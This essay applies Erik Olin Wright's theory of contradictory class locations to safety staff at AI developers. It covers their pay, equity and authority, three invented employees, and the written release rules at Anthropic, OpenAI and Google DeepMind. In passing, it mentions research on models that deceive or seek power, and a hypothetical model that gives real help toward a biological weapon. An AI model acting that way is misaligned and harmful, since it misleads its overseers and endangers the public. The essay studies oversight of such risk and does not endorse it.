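# Contradictory class locations and the divided loyalties of safety researchers employed by AI developers

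## Safety staff at AI developers and the problem of divided loyalty

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of those models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such staff. Their position is unusual because their employer makes its money by putting models into use, yet pays them in part to look for reasons to delay a model's release or require further safeguards first. Many safety staff also supervise colleagues and own shares in the company.

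The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1947–2019) argued that some jobs place people in two classes at once, and he spent much of his career studying these "contradictory class locations". A manager, for example, commands workers as an owner would but can lose the job like any worker. Wright was writing about managers and experts, decades before AI developers existed. His idea may help explain how safety staff weigh danger against their employer's interests, but that depends partly on what they do, how the company pays them, and what problem Wright wanted to solve.

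### What safety staff do

Job advertisements give a fair picture of the work, though companies write them to attract applicants. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a senior post. The researcher demonstrates how a model could go wrong, turns these demonstrations into repeatable tests for behaviour such as deception or power-seeking, and studies why protective measures fail. The researcher mentors colleagues but does not manage them, but OpenAI still promises that the researcher's insights will "directly influence" product launches. At Anthropic, safety experiments inform the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe their team's role at Google DeepMind mainly as producing evidence that can settle factual disagreements about risk, and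 say they prefer this to advocacy.

More senior safety staff do a different kind of work. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* advertises for an executive to lead a small team on severe risks, oversee the design of safeguards in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and ensure that test results inform launch decisions. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the post includes setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs additional safeguards or restrictions. These duties come close to a say in the release decision, which covers whether, when and with what safeguards a model goes into use. But "inform" is a weak term, and neither description gives the executive a veto or the final say.

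### Where safety and the employer's interests collide

Release dates are the obvious source of conflict. If a test result shows that another month of work is needed, the developer loses a month of revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, described the effect in an interview that Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Scoop*: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

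Safety staff also depend on their employer for computing power. Farquhar and Shah list access to the newest models, to information about how the company made them and to "substantial amounts of compute" among the reasons to join, because some safety research would be hard to do anywhere else. But safety experiments compete for processors with training the next product and serving customers, and the company decides which comes first.

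Publication is another source of conflict, because a finding that a product is dangerous can hurt sales or attract regulators. OpenAI's advertisement for the misalignment post mentions "internal or external papers", so some results may never be published outside the company. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, and argued that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies study. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. But the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial pressure is unlikely to be the only cause, and a count of published papers cannot show how much a company withheld.

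The conflict is most visible when employees criticise the company in public. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who had been building safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a single week. Coxon's resignation in September differed in that important colleagues who stayed at the company openly said they shared the fear of a race towards disaster, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers who led a rebellion at their companies.

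Safety work can serve the employer's interests, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety. If customers rewarded safety fully, divided loyalty would seldom arise. But former employees and others close to the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

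### Salary, equity and vesting

Safety staff earn high salaries. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 a year for the misalignment post, and Fortune (2025) reported that it offered $555,000 for the head of preparedness post. Both offers included equity. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) gives a range of $350,000 to $500,000. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares. Shareholders gain when the company becomes more valuable and lose when its value falls.

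Employers rarely hand over the promised shares all at once. The shares vest, or become the employee's own, gradually, often over four years. In an account on the site of HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, a software engineer recalls that Google's standard package for new graduates was $100,000 in salary, a projected bonus of $15,000, and over $100,000 in stock that would vest over four years. Many schedules also have a "cliff", a date before which nothing vests, commonly at the end of the first year. Employees who leave or are dismissed usually forfeit whatever has not yet vested. Vesting thus gives people a reason to stay, though not always a sufficient one. Mills reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic.

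Vested shares in a private company have no open market, so employees generally can't sell them until the company arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Until then, an employee can own valuable shares but still live on their salary.

### Three invented employees

Ana, Ben and Chitra are invented. They work for the same imaginary developer.

Ana is a researcher who runs safety tests and manages nobody. She has been in the job for ten months and would lose her entire $2 million share grant if she left today, because none of it vests before month twelve. If the grant vests evenly over four years from her first day, she will own shares worth $500,000 if she stays two more months.

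Ben leads a team of eight and takes part in release reviews, meetings where staff go through the evidence on a model before it is released. He earns $400,000 a year and has a $4 million grant, half of it vested. If he left, he would lose the unvested $2 million and his salary.

Chitra is the executive in charge of safety and advises the chief executive on releases. She owns $50 million of vested shares and would keep them if she left. But a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $5 million, more than Ben's entire grant.

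### Why the middle puzzled Marxists

Ana, Ben and Chitra don't fit easily into the early Marxist picture of society. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels saw society splitting into "two great hostile camps", the bourgeoisie, which owns the means of production, and the proletariat, which owns none and lives by selling its labour. The means of production include factories and machines, and for an AI developer one might add data centres and models. All three work for an employer, but Chitra could stop tomorrow and live off her shares.

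In the chapter on classes in *Capital Vol. III Part VII*, which counts landowners as a third great class, Marx conceded that "middle and intermediate strata" blurred the lines between classes even in England, the most developed case. He set them aside because he expected capitalism to go on separating workers from the means of production. He then asked what constitutes a class, and objected that the apparent answer, source of income, would make physicians and officials two further classes and split landowners into owners of vineyards, forests and mines. The manuscript stops there.

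Meanwhile, the middle grew. *The ‘New Middle Class’ and socialists* reports that in Britain between 1911 and 1971, professionals rose from 4% to 11% of the workforce and clerical employees from 5% to 14%, while employers and managers rose only from 10% to 12%. Wright (1985), in *Classes*, accepted that self-employment had declined for most of the century, much as Marx expected, but saw that managerial hierarchies and expert occupations had expanded among wage earners. Wright had first met the difficulty of classifying people in the middle as a graduate student, when he and a colleague, Luca Perrone, wanted to measure how class affects income. To run the statistics, they had to assign every person to a class, and many people seemed neither bourgeois nor proletarian.

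*A General Framework for the Analysis of Class Structure* (Wright, 1984) sorts Marxist responses to the "embarrassment" of the middle class into four. Some theorists called the middle class an illusion, which would make Ana and Ben ordinary workers. Others treated it as a segment of an existing class, and others as a new class. Wright himself had proposed the fourth response, that a manager's job lies in more than one class at once.

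According to Wright's summary in *Class Boundaries in Advanced Capitalist Societies*, the theorist Nicos Poulantzas counted as proletarian only manual workers who supervise nobody and directly produce surplus value, the value workers create beyond their wages, which the owner keeps. Poulantzas placed most other wage earners in a "new" petty bourgeoisie, although Marxists had until then used "petty bourgeoisie" only for small proprietors. *A class act* cites Wright's estimate that this category would have included 70% of the American labour force in 1969. A category that large, which includes both secretaries and engineers, is of little use for explaining how any of them behave.

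### From technology workers to safety staff

No published study appears to apply Wright's concept to safety staff at AI developers, so this section has to draw on Wright's own texts and on writing about technology workers in general.

Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* comes closest to addressing this problem. It places well-paid office staff at technology companies in contradictory class locations, able to side with either capital or labour. One of its main cases is the Google walkout of November 2018, when more than 20,000 employees and contractors left their offices after reports that management had protected an executive whom colleagues accused of sexual harassment. Tarnoff argues that contact with cafeteria workers and security guards who were organising unions had helped some office staff to see themselves as workers too. He also records that microwave tube firms in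 what became Silicon Valley introduced stock options in the 1930s and 1940s as an explicitly anti-union measure, so the idea of using shares to secure loyalty predates the software industry.

Gnisa (2025), in *Tech workers as producers of technology in digital capitalism*, reviewed research on engineers and technology workers and found a gap. Most recent studies trace political action by technical experts to threats against their own pay, jobs or autonomy, which doesn't account for several of the best-known protests, which were about the product. In 2018, for example, Google's engineers stopped the company's work on Project Maven, which was developing AI-supported drones with the Pentagon, and their demand was unrelated to wages. Safety staff object to products as part of their job, so researchers who look only for grievances about pay and conditions will miss most of their objections.

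Other writers touch on the subject in passing. *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, a conference paper, draws on Wright to examine how AI alters the balance of power between capital and labour, not how safety staff behave. The Jackpot's *The Social Codes and Class Identity of Tech Workers*, a review of a book by the researcher Robert Dorschel, lists "AI alignment" efforts beside corporate hackathons among the ways capital wins over socially minded workers. On that reading, safety work is itself a way to secure loyalty, which leaves little divided loyalty to explain. But the review gives no argument for this claim, and the resignations of 2026 are hard to reconcile with it.

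### What an explanation must do

Suppose a week before a planned release, Ana's tests suggest that the new model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Ben has to take the result to the release review. Chitra has to advise a chief executive who wants to launch on time and strengthen the safeguards afterwards.

Anyone who wants to explain what happens next has to say whether each job pushes its holder towards delay or release, and how strongly, at least compared with the others. For example, is Ana, two months short of her first shares, under more pressure than Ben or less? They also have to say what each of the three will do. Ana might keep quiet, object inside the company, resign, or warn the public. Ben and Chitra can also refuse to endorse the release. Calling all three "torn" explains nothing, because the word fits every outcome. The answer should also come before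 the event, because afterwards it is just as easy to attribute a resignation to Ana's position as a worker as it is to attribute silence to her prospect of owning shares.

Wright claimed less than this in *Classes*. He argued that class structure limits how people think and organise, but allowed that race, gender or legal institutions might account for the most important differences within those limits. In the preface, he mentions the research grants, travel and comfortable life that academic success had brought him. He wrote that, as a Marxist, he could not suppose all this had no effect on him, but he did not know whether his work had gained or suffered from it.

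A fair test would therefore compare many researchers in Ana's position with many executives in Chitra's, rather than demand certainty about Ana. It would check whether one group argues for delay more often than the other, and whether the difference is in the direction one would expect from their class locations.

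## Wright's concept of a contradictory class location

Wright revised his account of what makes a class location contradictory over nearly thirty years. In the 1970s he based it on control, and a manager's location was contradictory because managers give orders to some people and take them from others. By the mid-1980s he based it on exploitation, which he defined as a relation in which one group is better off because another is worse off, and takes part of the fruits of the other's labour. On this account, a manager loses from the unequal ownership of capital but gains from the unequal control of the workplace. Wright later drew finer distinctions, including one that bears directly on employees who own shares. Anyone who applies the concept has to say which version they mean, because the same employee can be classified differently under different versions.

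### Control over investment, equipment and people

Wright's concept came from a problem in classifying the survey data that he and Perrone used in their study of income. The data recorded whether people were self-employed and whether they supervised others. Self-employed people with subordinates were capitalists, those without were petty bourgeois, and employees without subordinates were workers. Employees who supervised others fit none of these classes, and Wright recalls in *Classes* that he and Perrone at first called their position "ambiguous". The anthropologist Brigit O'Laughlin suggested "contradictory" instead, in a passing remark at a seminar. The new term placed the conflict in the job itself rather than treating the case as a flaw in the classification.

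By the time Wright published the concept in 1976, he had replaced the single question about supervision with three kinds of control. Wright (1977) lists them in *Class Structure and Occupation* as control over money capital (deciding where investment goes), physical capital (deciding how to use the means of production) and labour (supervising and disciplining people at work). Capitalists have all three, workers have none, and managers typically direct equipment and people but have no say over investment.

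Wright also graded each kind of control as full, partial, minimal or absent, so managers could be closer to one class or the other. A foreman is close to the workers. The head of a work team who only passes on instructions and has no power to punish anyone is a worker. Top managers merge with the bourgeoisie as they begin to take part in decisions about the company's overall investment.

Two other groups held mixed positions in this version. Small employers stood between the bourgeoisie and the petty bourgeoisie, because they hire people but still earn much of their income from their own work. Semi-autonomous employees stood between the petty bourgeoisie and the working class. They own no means of production and work for a wage, but they largely decide how to do their work and sometimes what to produce. Wright's example is an assistant professor at an elite university, who chooses what to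 research and how to teach but has little control over the university. Wright also put research scientists in this group.

Wright called these positions contradictory because, on his account, the people in them share interests with two classes. Critics pointed out that Marxists already describe the relation between workers and capitalists as contradictory, which would make the ordinary worker's location the most contradictory. Wright answered that his phrase was short for "contradictory locations within contradictory class relations". A manager's interests conflict with one another because the interests of workers and capitalists conflict.

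The 1977 paper also distinguishes an occupation, which is a set of technical tasks, from a class location, which is a relation to other people in production. Using a 1969 survey of 1,533 working Americans, Wright found that 39% of people in craft occupations were workers, 38% were managers or supervisors, 15% were semi-autonomous, and the rest were self-employed or employers. A job title is therefore a poor guide to class location. But his measures were crude. He counted anyone who said they supervised somebody, apart from teachers, as a manager or supervisor, and he measured autonomy by asking people to describe their own jobs. Nearly half said that having a lot of freedom described their job well.

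### Rivals that put every job in one class

Poulantzas defined the working class so narrowly that it excluded most wage earners. He counted managers as bourgeois and put most of the other excluded wage earners in the same class as shopkeepers and artisans, because he thought both groups were individualistic, hostile to the working class, and caught between the two main classes when these came into conflict. Wright objected that a bank employee could not possibly occupy the same position in production as a self-employed baker, who owns a business.

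In a 1977 essay, the American writers Barbara and John Ehrenreich instead proposed a new class, the "professional-managerial class", made up of salaried people such as teachers, engineers and managers. In their view, these people share a role in reproducing capitalist class relations, for example by training, organising and advising others. Wright granted that such people can organise on their own behalf and may well think in distinctive ways, but he doubted that they shared an interest based on exploitation. Some direct workers and perhaps have a say in investment. Teachers and nurses, however, may have no authority over any other employee, and technical staff often work on problems that their superiors set.

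Wright rejected an assumption all his rivals shared, that each job belongs to one class at most. A theory that places a researcher and the head of her department in the same professional-managerial class suggests that they will tend to side with each other when the owners threaten their professional independence. In Wright's theory, the head's authority can put her in a contradictory location, so she may side with the owners. The theory also gives a reason why the researcher is less likely to do so.

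### Why control was not enough

Wright had trouble turning the early version of the concept into a questionnaire, and semi-autonomy caused the worst problems. School janitors who also did odd jobs came out as more autonomous than airline pilots. A research technician could change class by moving from a laboratory whose head trusted technicians with nothing to one whose head avoided making decisions, even if the job was otherwise the same. Class location was supposed to be a stable feature of a job, but here it depended on who the boss was.

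Wright also could not explain why autonomy should set anyone against the working class. He tried to argue that workers want collective control over their work, which would conflict with a professional's individual control, but he admitted that the two can coexist. He concluded that only managers and supervisors were clearly "contradictory" and that the other mixed positions were at most "dual" or "heterogeneous".

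Wright's main objection to his own theory was that it rested on domination. It defined managers as people who dominate some and submit to others, and he came to think that their interests can't be inferred from this. Parents dominate small children, for example, but this does not necessarily give them opposed interests. Even if orders at work, unlike a parent's, usually benefit the person who gives them, Wright's point is that the conflict comes from the benefit rather than the order.

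He had two further reasons, which matter less outside Marxism. A theory centred on domination makes class one form of oppression among others, such as those of race and sex, and Wright wanted class to remain central to explaining history. He also wanted a theory that could describe the Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of the means of production but still had a privileged bureaucracy. His first scheme had no category for people whose advantages came from running a state-owned economy.

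### Roemer's withdrawal test

Wright found a replacement in the work of John Roemer, an economist who belonged to the same circle of Marxist scholars. Roemer had used mathematical models to show that exploitation does not require wages. He imagined two islands with the same unequal distribution of productive property. People could sell their labour on one island, while on the other they could not but could instead borrow equipment at interest. Wright reports that each individual was exploiter or exploited to exactly the same extent on both islands. Wright had earlier insisted that bossing people at work was part of what defines class, but he now agreed with Roemer that the basis of class is control over productive property.

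Roemer then devised a general test. He treated an economy as a game that a group of players could leave, and asked who would gain and who would lose. Call the group S and everyone else S′. S′ exploits S if:

1. there is a feasible alternative in which S would be better off than it is now; and
2. in that alternative, S′ would be worse off than it is now.

The alternative depends on what S may take with it. In Roemer's test for capitalist exploitation, S leaves with its per capita share of all transferable property, such as land and machines.

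In a hypothetical economy of ten people and ten machines, a person produces 100 bags of grain a year with a machine and 30 by hand. One person owns all the machines. She works one herself and hires the other nine people to work the rest for 50 bags each. Her income is 100 bags from her own work and 9 × (100 − 50) = 450 from theirs, or 550 in total.

If the nine leave with nine machines, their per capita share, each produces and keeps 100 bags instead of receiving 50. The former owner is left with one machine and 100 bags, 450 fewer than before. Both conditions hold, so she counts as a capitalist exploiter.

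If the nine could take only what they already own, they would not count as exploited, because without machines they would produce 30 bags each, which is less than their wage. This is Roemer's test for feudal exploitation. A serf counts as exploited under it because he would gain by leaving with his own possessions and escaping his obligations to the lord. Roemer argued that economists who deny that capitalists exploit workers are generally applying this feudal rule. The two sides therefore disagree about which rule to apply, and the arithmetic cannot settle that.

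The two conditions are also met in some cases that nobody would call exploitation. If one island has many machines and another has few, the poor islanders would gain from equal shares even if the islands had never been in contact. Roemer therefore added that S′ must dominate S, meaning that S′ prevents S from leaving on the new terms. Wright also required that the exploiter take some of the fruits of the other group's labour. He calls cases without this "economic oppression". If the nine workers disappeared, the owner's income would fall from 550 bags to 100, so she needs them. An eleventh person whom she refuses to hire would also gain from an equal division of the machines, but the owner would lose nothing if that person disappeared.

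To extend the example to people in the middle, suppose the owner now pays 90 bags to a worker with a scarce skill and 150 to another who works a machine and also supervises the rest. The other seven still receive 50 each.

| Person | Income now | Income with equal shares of machines | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of seven ordinary workers | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Expert | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| Supervisor | 150 | 100 | −50 |
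| Owner | 410 | 100 | −310 |

The supervisor owns no machines and lives on a wage, but would still lose if everyone had an equal share. The expert would gain, though much less than an ordinary worker. Wright thought that top managers in large corporations were almost certainly exploiters on balance because of their very high salaries.

All these figures assume that a machine yields 100 bags whoever owns it and however people organise the work. If output fell to 45 bags per machine without the owner and the supervisor in charge, the seven ordinary workers would lose by leaving, and so would not count as exploited under the test. The result is therefore only as reliable as one's estimate of how the alternative would work. Wright recognised part of this difficulty in a note to his 1984 article, where he allowed that a society without exploitation based on skill or organisation might be utopian,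 because it could leave people with too little incentive.

### Organization assets and skill assets

Wright introduced "organization assets" to explain why the supervisor earns 150 bags, because owning machines explains neither this income nor the expert's 90 bags. Adam Smith and Marx had both observed that a good division of tasks raises output even with the same people and machines. Wright concluded that organisation is a productive resource in its own right, and that managers in a capitalist company largely control it, within limits that the owners set. Under his adaptation of Roemer's test, managers exploit other employees if the others would gain, and managers would lose, from democratic control over how the company organises work. Some people would still hold positions of responsibility under democratic control, but those positions would give them no personal claim on the surplus.

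The expert has skill assets. Long training alone does not make someone an exploiter, because higher pay may just cover the cost of the training. Suppose the expert's training costs the equivalent of 10 bags a year. A wage of 60 bags would match the ordinary wage and cover that cost. The other 30 bags in the expert's wage are a rent, which the expert can get only because the skill is scarce. According to Wright, a skill can be scarce because few people have the talent for it, something restricts access to the training, or the law bars people without a certificate from using it.

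It is less obvious that the expert takes those 30 bags from anyone. Wright's answer is clearest for credentials. A credential keeps competitors out, which raises the expert's wage and therefore the price of whatever the expert helps to produce, so other people pay more than they would if anyone could train. Wright admitted that he had no rigorous defence of this view for natural talent, and compared the extra income from talent to the rent from unusually fertile land.

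With these additions, a job is contradictory if its holder loses from the unequal ownership of capital but gains from the unequal distribution of organisation or skill. Wright tested the idea against incomes in a survey from around 1980. American workers with neither organisational nor skill assets earned just over $11,000 a year on average, and capitalists over $52,000. Incomes rose only modestly with authority alone or credentials alone, but steeply for people who had both. Wright predicted this pattern, but one would also expect it if companies paid people for what they contribute, so it can't show that the extra income comes from exploitation.

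Wright thought people in such jobs had three broad options. They could use their extra income to buy their way into the dominant class, ally with it, or ally with workers. He expected most to try the first, for example by buying shares. The dominant class can encourage this by making entry easy, or it can pay people in the middle so much that they have little reason left to oppose it. Both policies are expensive. He expected alliances with workers to become more likely when employers make middle-class jobs more routine and reduce the skill or authority they involve.

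He also had doubts about both assets. Managers control a company's organisation but can't sell it, so calling it their property is odd. Skill may produce a rent without producing a class. A lord and a serf, or a capitalist and an employee, stand in a definite relation, but an expert and a non-expert may have no dealings with each other. Wright suggested that differences of skill might be better understood as divisions within a class.

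### Loyalty rents and skill rents

In *Classes*, Wright discussed an alternative explanation of managers' extra pay that became important later. The extra pay might have less to do with organization as an asset than with the difficulty of supervising managers. Some jobs are hard to define and monitor, yet a great deal depends on how conscientiously people do them. Threats work badly in such jobs because the employer can't easily tell who is slacking. Wright concluded that employers rely on rewards instead, especially the prospect of a better-paid career, and he called the extra pay a "loyalty dividend". He kept organization assets in his theory at the time because managers have a particular relation to other employees, which people in hard-to-monitor jobs need not have.

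In *Class Counts* (1997), Wright sorted employees by authority and scarce skill. He reinterpreted managers' extra pay as a loyalty rent, which is pay above the going rate that employers give to secure the commitment of people who are hard to monitor. Experts could receive a skill rent, which is pay above the cost of acquiring their skill. Suppose the supervisor with 150 bags could earn 110 in a job that uses the same skills but needs no special commitment. The other 40 bags are a loyalty rent attached to the post, so the supervisor would lose them by moving to that job. A skill rent is easier to keep when changing jobs, because other employers will pay for the same scarce skill.

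Authority and skill each have three levels, which gives nine locations for employees:

| | Expert skills | Intermediate skills | No scarce skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managers** | Expert managers | Skilled managers | Non-skilled managers |
| **Supervisors** | Expert supervisors | Skilled supervisors | Non-skilled supervisors |
| **No authority over others** | Experts | Skilled workers | Non-skilled workers |

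Managers take part in decisions about how the organisation runs, whereas supervisors only have authority over subordinates. Owners occupy three more locations: capitalists, small employers, and the petty bourgeoisie, who employ few people or none. Wright had used a similar grid of twelve locations in 1984, with credentials in place of skills, and later compared people's attitudes across such grids. But he objected to calling his work a "12-class model". A location is a position within class relations, and the number of locations to distinguish depends on the research question. For his research on class compromise, he used only workers and capitalists.

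Wright changed how he classified professionals who have rare skills but manage nobody. In the 1970s he called them semi-autonomous employees, and from 1985 onwards he called them experts. The first label refers to their freedom at work, and the second to their knowledge and credentials. A scientist with a scarce skill and a controlling boss would therefore count as an expert but not as a semi-autonomous employee.

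### Sørensen's objection

If rents explain why managers and experts earn more, they may also explain all exploitation. The sociologist Aage Sørensen argued for this view in "Toward a Sounder Basis for Class Analysis", an essay that Wright (2015) discusses in a chapter of *Understanding Class*. Sørensen defines a rent as the part of an income that exceeds what the same asset would earn under perfect competition. He equates exploitation with receiving rents, because rents make one person better off at another's expense.

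Sørensen's definition reverses parts of Wright's account. Suppose that in the machine economy 50 bags is the competitive wage for ordinary workers, and that the owner receives only the competitive return on her machines. The owner then exploits nobody, but the expert, whose scarce skill brings in an extra 30 bags, is an exploiter. In the same way, an employee with a large rent could be an exploiter while the shareholders who employ them are not.

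Sørensen also saw no need for Wright's requirement that exploiters take the fruits of other people's labour. European settlers in North America seized land without depending on Native American labour, and this created opposed interests and conflict. If the concept of exploitation is meant to identify opposed interests, the requirement seems to add nothing.

In *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, a chapter he drafted in 2004, Wright replied that the requirement affects how the conflict unfolds. White settlers took land in both North America and southern Africa, but in southern Africa they relied on indigenous people as tenant farmers, farm labourers and later mineworkers. Settlers who needed no labour could pursue genocide, and in North America some did. An exploiter who depends on other people's work needs them alive and has to obtain their effort. People always keep some control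 over how hard they work, which gives them a form of power, so the exploiter must pay for supervision or win their consent.

Wright's reply is convincing about dependence. It explains why an employer would spend money on loyalty, and Wright noted that one can accept this explanation without thinking that employers do anything wrong. Economists study the same problem when they ask how an employer can get an employee to act in the employer's interest. But the reply does not establish that an owner who earns only a competitive return exploits her workers. That conclusion depends on Roemer's rule that everyone may leave with an equal share of the machines, and Sørensen's definition gives no reason to accept that rule.

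### Five ways to complicate a class location

The 2004 chapter also contains Wright's clearest account of which jobs are contradictory. He defines class relations as unequal rights and powers over productive resources and over what they yield. Someone who collects old machines is not a capitalist, because a capitalist puts machines to use, hires people to work them and takes the profit. Wright then gives five reasons why a person's location within class relations can be more complicated than "worker" or "capitalist":

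- **Unbundled powers:** owners can hand over some of their powers and keep others.
- **Multiple locations:** one person can hold two class locations at once.
- **Careers:** a job can be a step on the way to a job in another class.
- **Strata:** people in the same location can have very different amounts of wealth, power or skill.
- **Families:** marriage or kinship can tie people to a class other than the one their own job puts them in.

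A contradictory class location in the strict sense arises only when the powers of capitalists are unbundled, so that one job combines some of those powers with a worker's dependence on the owners. Managers hire and fire people and decide on new technology, as capitalists do. But they generally can't sell a factory and spend the proceeds, and the owners can dismiss them.

Wright adds skilled professionals as "another candidate". Employers cannot effectively direct work they don't fully understand, so these professionals have in practice acquired some of the employer's powers. This comes close to the autonomy criterion he had given up in 1985, and the case of the technician with the lazy boss is still a problem for it. But where skill only brings a higher wage, he places skilled and unskilled employees in different strata of the working class, even if the skilled ones earn a considerable rent.

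Careers matter because people have an interest in where their job is likely to lead. In some companies, most managers start out in ordinary jobs and expect to be promoted, so their interests already differ from those of the workers alongside them. Because promotion is never certain, their class location is partly uncertain too. Wright calls this temporal complexity, and such a job can be called a temporal class location.

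Family ties produce what Wright calls mediated locations. A typist who is married to a corporate manager has a working-class job, but her interests also depend on her husband's position. By Wright's count, about a third of two-earner American couples in the 1980s had jobs in different classes, and around 12% of adults lived in such households.

Wright treats employee share ownership as a case of multiple locations. Workers whose company has a genuine employee share plan are still workers, but they are also in a capitalist location, "if only to a limited extent", just as a factory worker who moonlights as a self-employed carpenter is in two locations. In 1984 he had gone further, writing that managers and professionals who save enough from high salaries to become significant owners of capital begin to move into the bourgeoisie. The two descriptions are compatible if the effect depends on how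 much capital an employee owns, but Wright does not say how many shares it takes to begin that move.

Wright is not entirely consistent about where shares belong. Earlier in the same chapter, he lists employee stock options next to the delegation of authority to managers as ways companies divide up and redistribute the rights of ownership, which would suggest treating shares as unbundled powers. When he turns to individual people, though, he puts shares under multiple locations, and there is a good reason to follow him. Ben, the invented team leader, can't separate his authority over eight people from his dependence on the company, because he has that authority only while he holds a job from which it can dismiss him. But he could sell his vested shares, once there is a buyer, and keep his job, or he could resign and keep the shares.

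## Authority and scarce skill in safety jobs

Wright sorted employees by authority and by scarce skill. Safety staff at AI developers have scarce skills. Their authority is harder to judge, because a "head of safety" may be able to stop a product or may only attend meetings about it. Authority also includes supervising subordinates, helping to set company policy, and controlling investment, and companies often give these powers to different people.

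### Three powers in three jobs

At an AI developer, someone who has a say in company policy might help decide which tests every model must pass before release. Someone who controls investment decides how much the company spends on its next model, its products and its safety research, and much of that decision concerns computing power.

| | Supervises subordinates | Takes part in company policy | Controls investment |
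|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | No | No | No |
| **Ben** | Yes, a team of eight | Perhaps, through release reviews | No |
| **Chitra** | Yes, all safety staff | Yes, if advising the chief executive counts | Only within the safety budget |

Ana is an expert with no authority. Her test result may well change a release, but she has no say in that decision, just as a hospital technician has no say in a patient's treatment even when the technician's test result changes it.

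Ben is certainly a supervisor. He is also a manager in Wright's sense if his objection at the release review can send the model back for more work, because he then takes part in policy. If he only presents his team's evidence and others decide, he is an adviser. Wright's surveys of the 1980s had a separate category, "advisor-managers", for people who gave advice on policy decisions but did not make them.

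The same difference matters for Chitra. Suppose the chief executive follows her advice on nine releases out of ten. The tenth may be the release with the most money at stake, so she may have less power than she seems to. Her control over investment is also narrow, because she can divide the safety budget between projects but can't take computing power from a product team.

### Who can stop a release

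Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which deals with catastrophic risks, is more explicit about named decision-makers than the other two developers' rules. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December. In-house experts assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for weaknesses. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. They then send their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect most of the board.

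The officer has real authority to approve release decisions, review major contracts and check whether the policy gets sufficient resources. But the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an analysis argues that a model adds relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models already pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the condition more broadly, as applying whenever the decision rests partly on this argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Under the policy's narrower wording, an officer who thought the argument played only a minor role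 could conclude that the report needed no further approval.

Other staff get information and a way to complain. At least 200 employees receive the full report, although before July all staff with regular clearance did. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, and can choose a recipient other than the officer. If Ana worked there and found that the report left out her result, she could complain but could not delay the model while someone investigated.

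Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the business. Under an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

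Google DeepMind is less specific about who decides. Under the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body, such as an internal council, accepts the case that it is safe. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the shareholder votes. They could in principle replace the directors to whom everyone on those councils ultimately answers.

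These are only the written rules. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it is very hard to know how well such companies govern themselves because they don't have to publish much.

### Founders and trustees at Anthropic

People who bought shares when Anthropic listed in November got little control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of stock, each with different rights:

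| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

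The control held by Anthropic's founders depends on a single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that they can give away 98% of their other shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. Without a majority among the founders, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

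The Trust chooses four of the seven directors. The Trust itself has five seats, one of which was empty when Lichtenberg wrote. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI research, so they depend heavily on briefings from the company and its safety staff.

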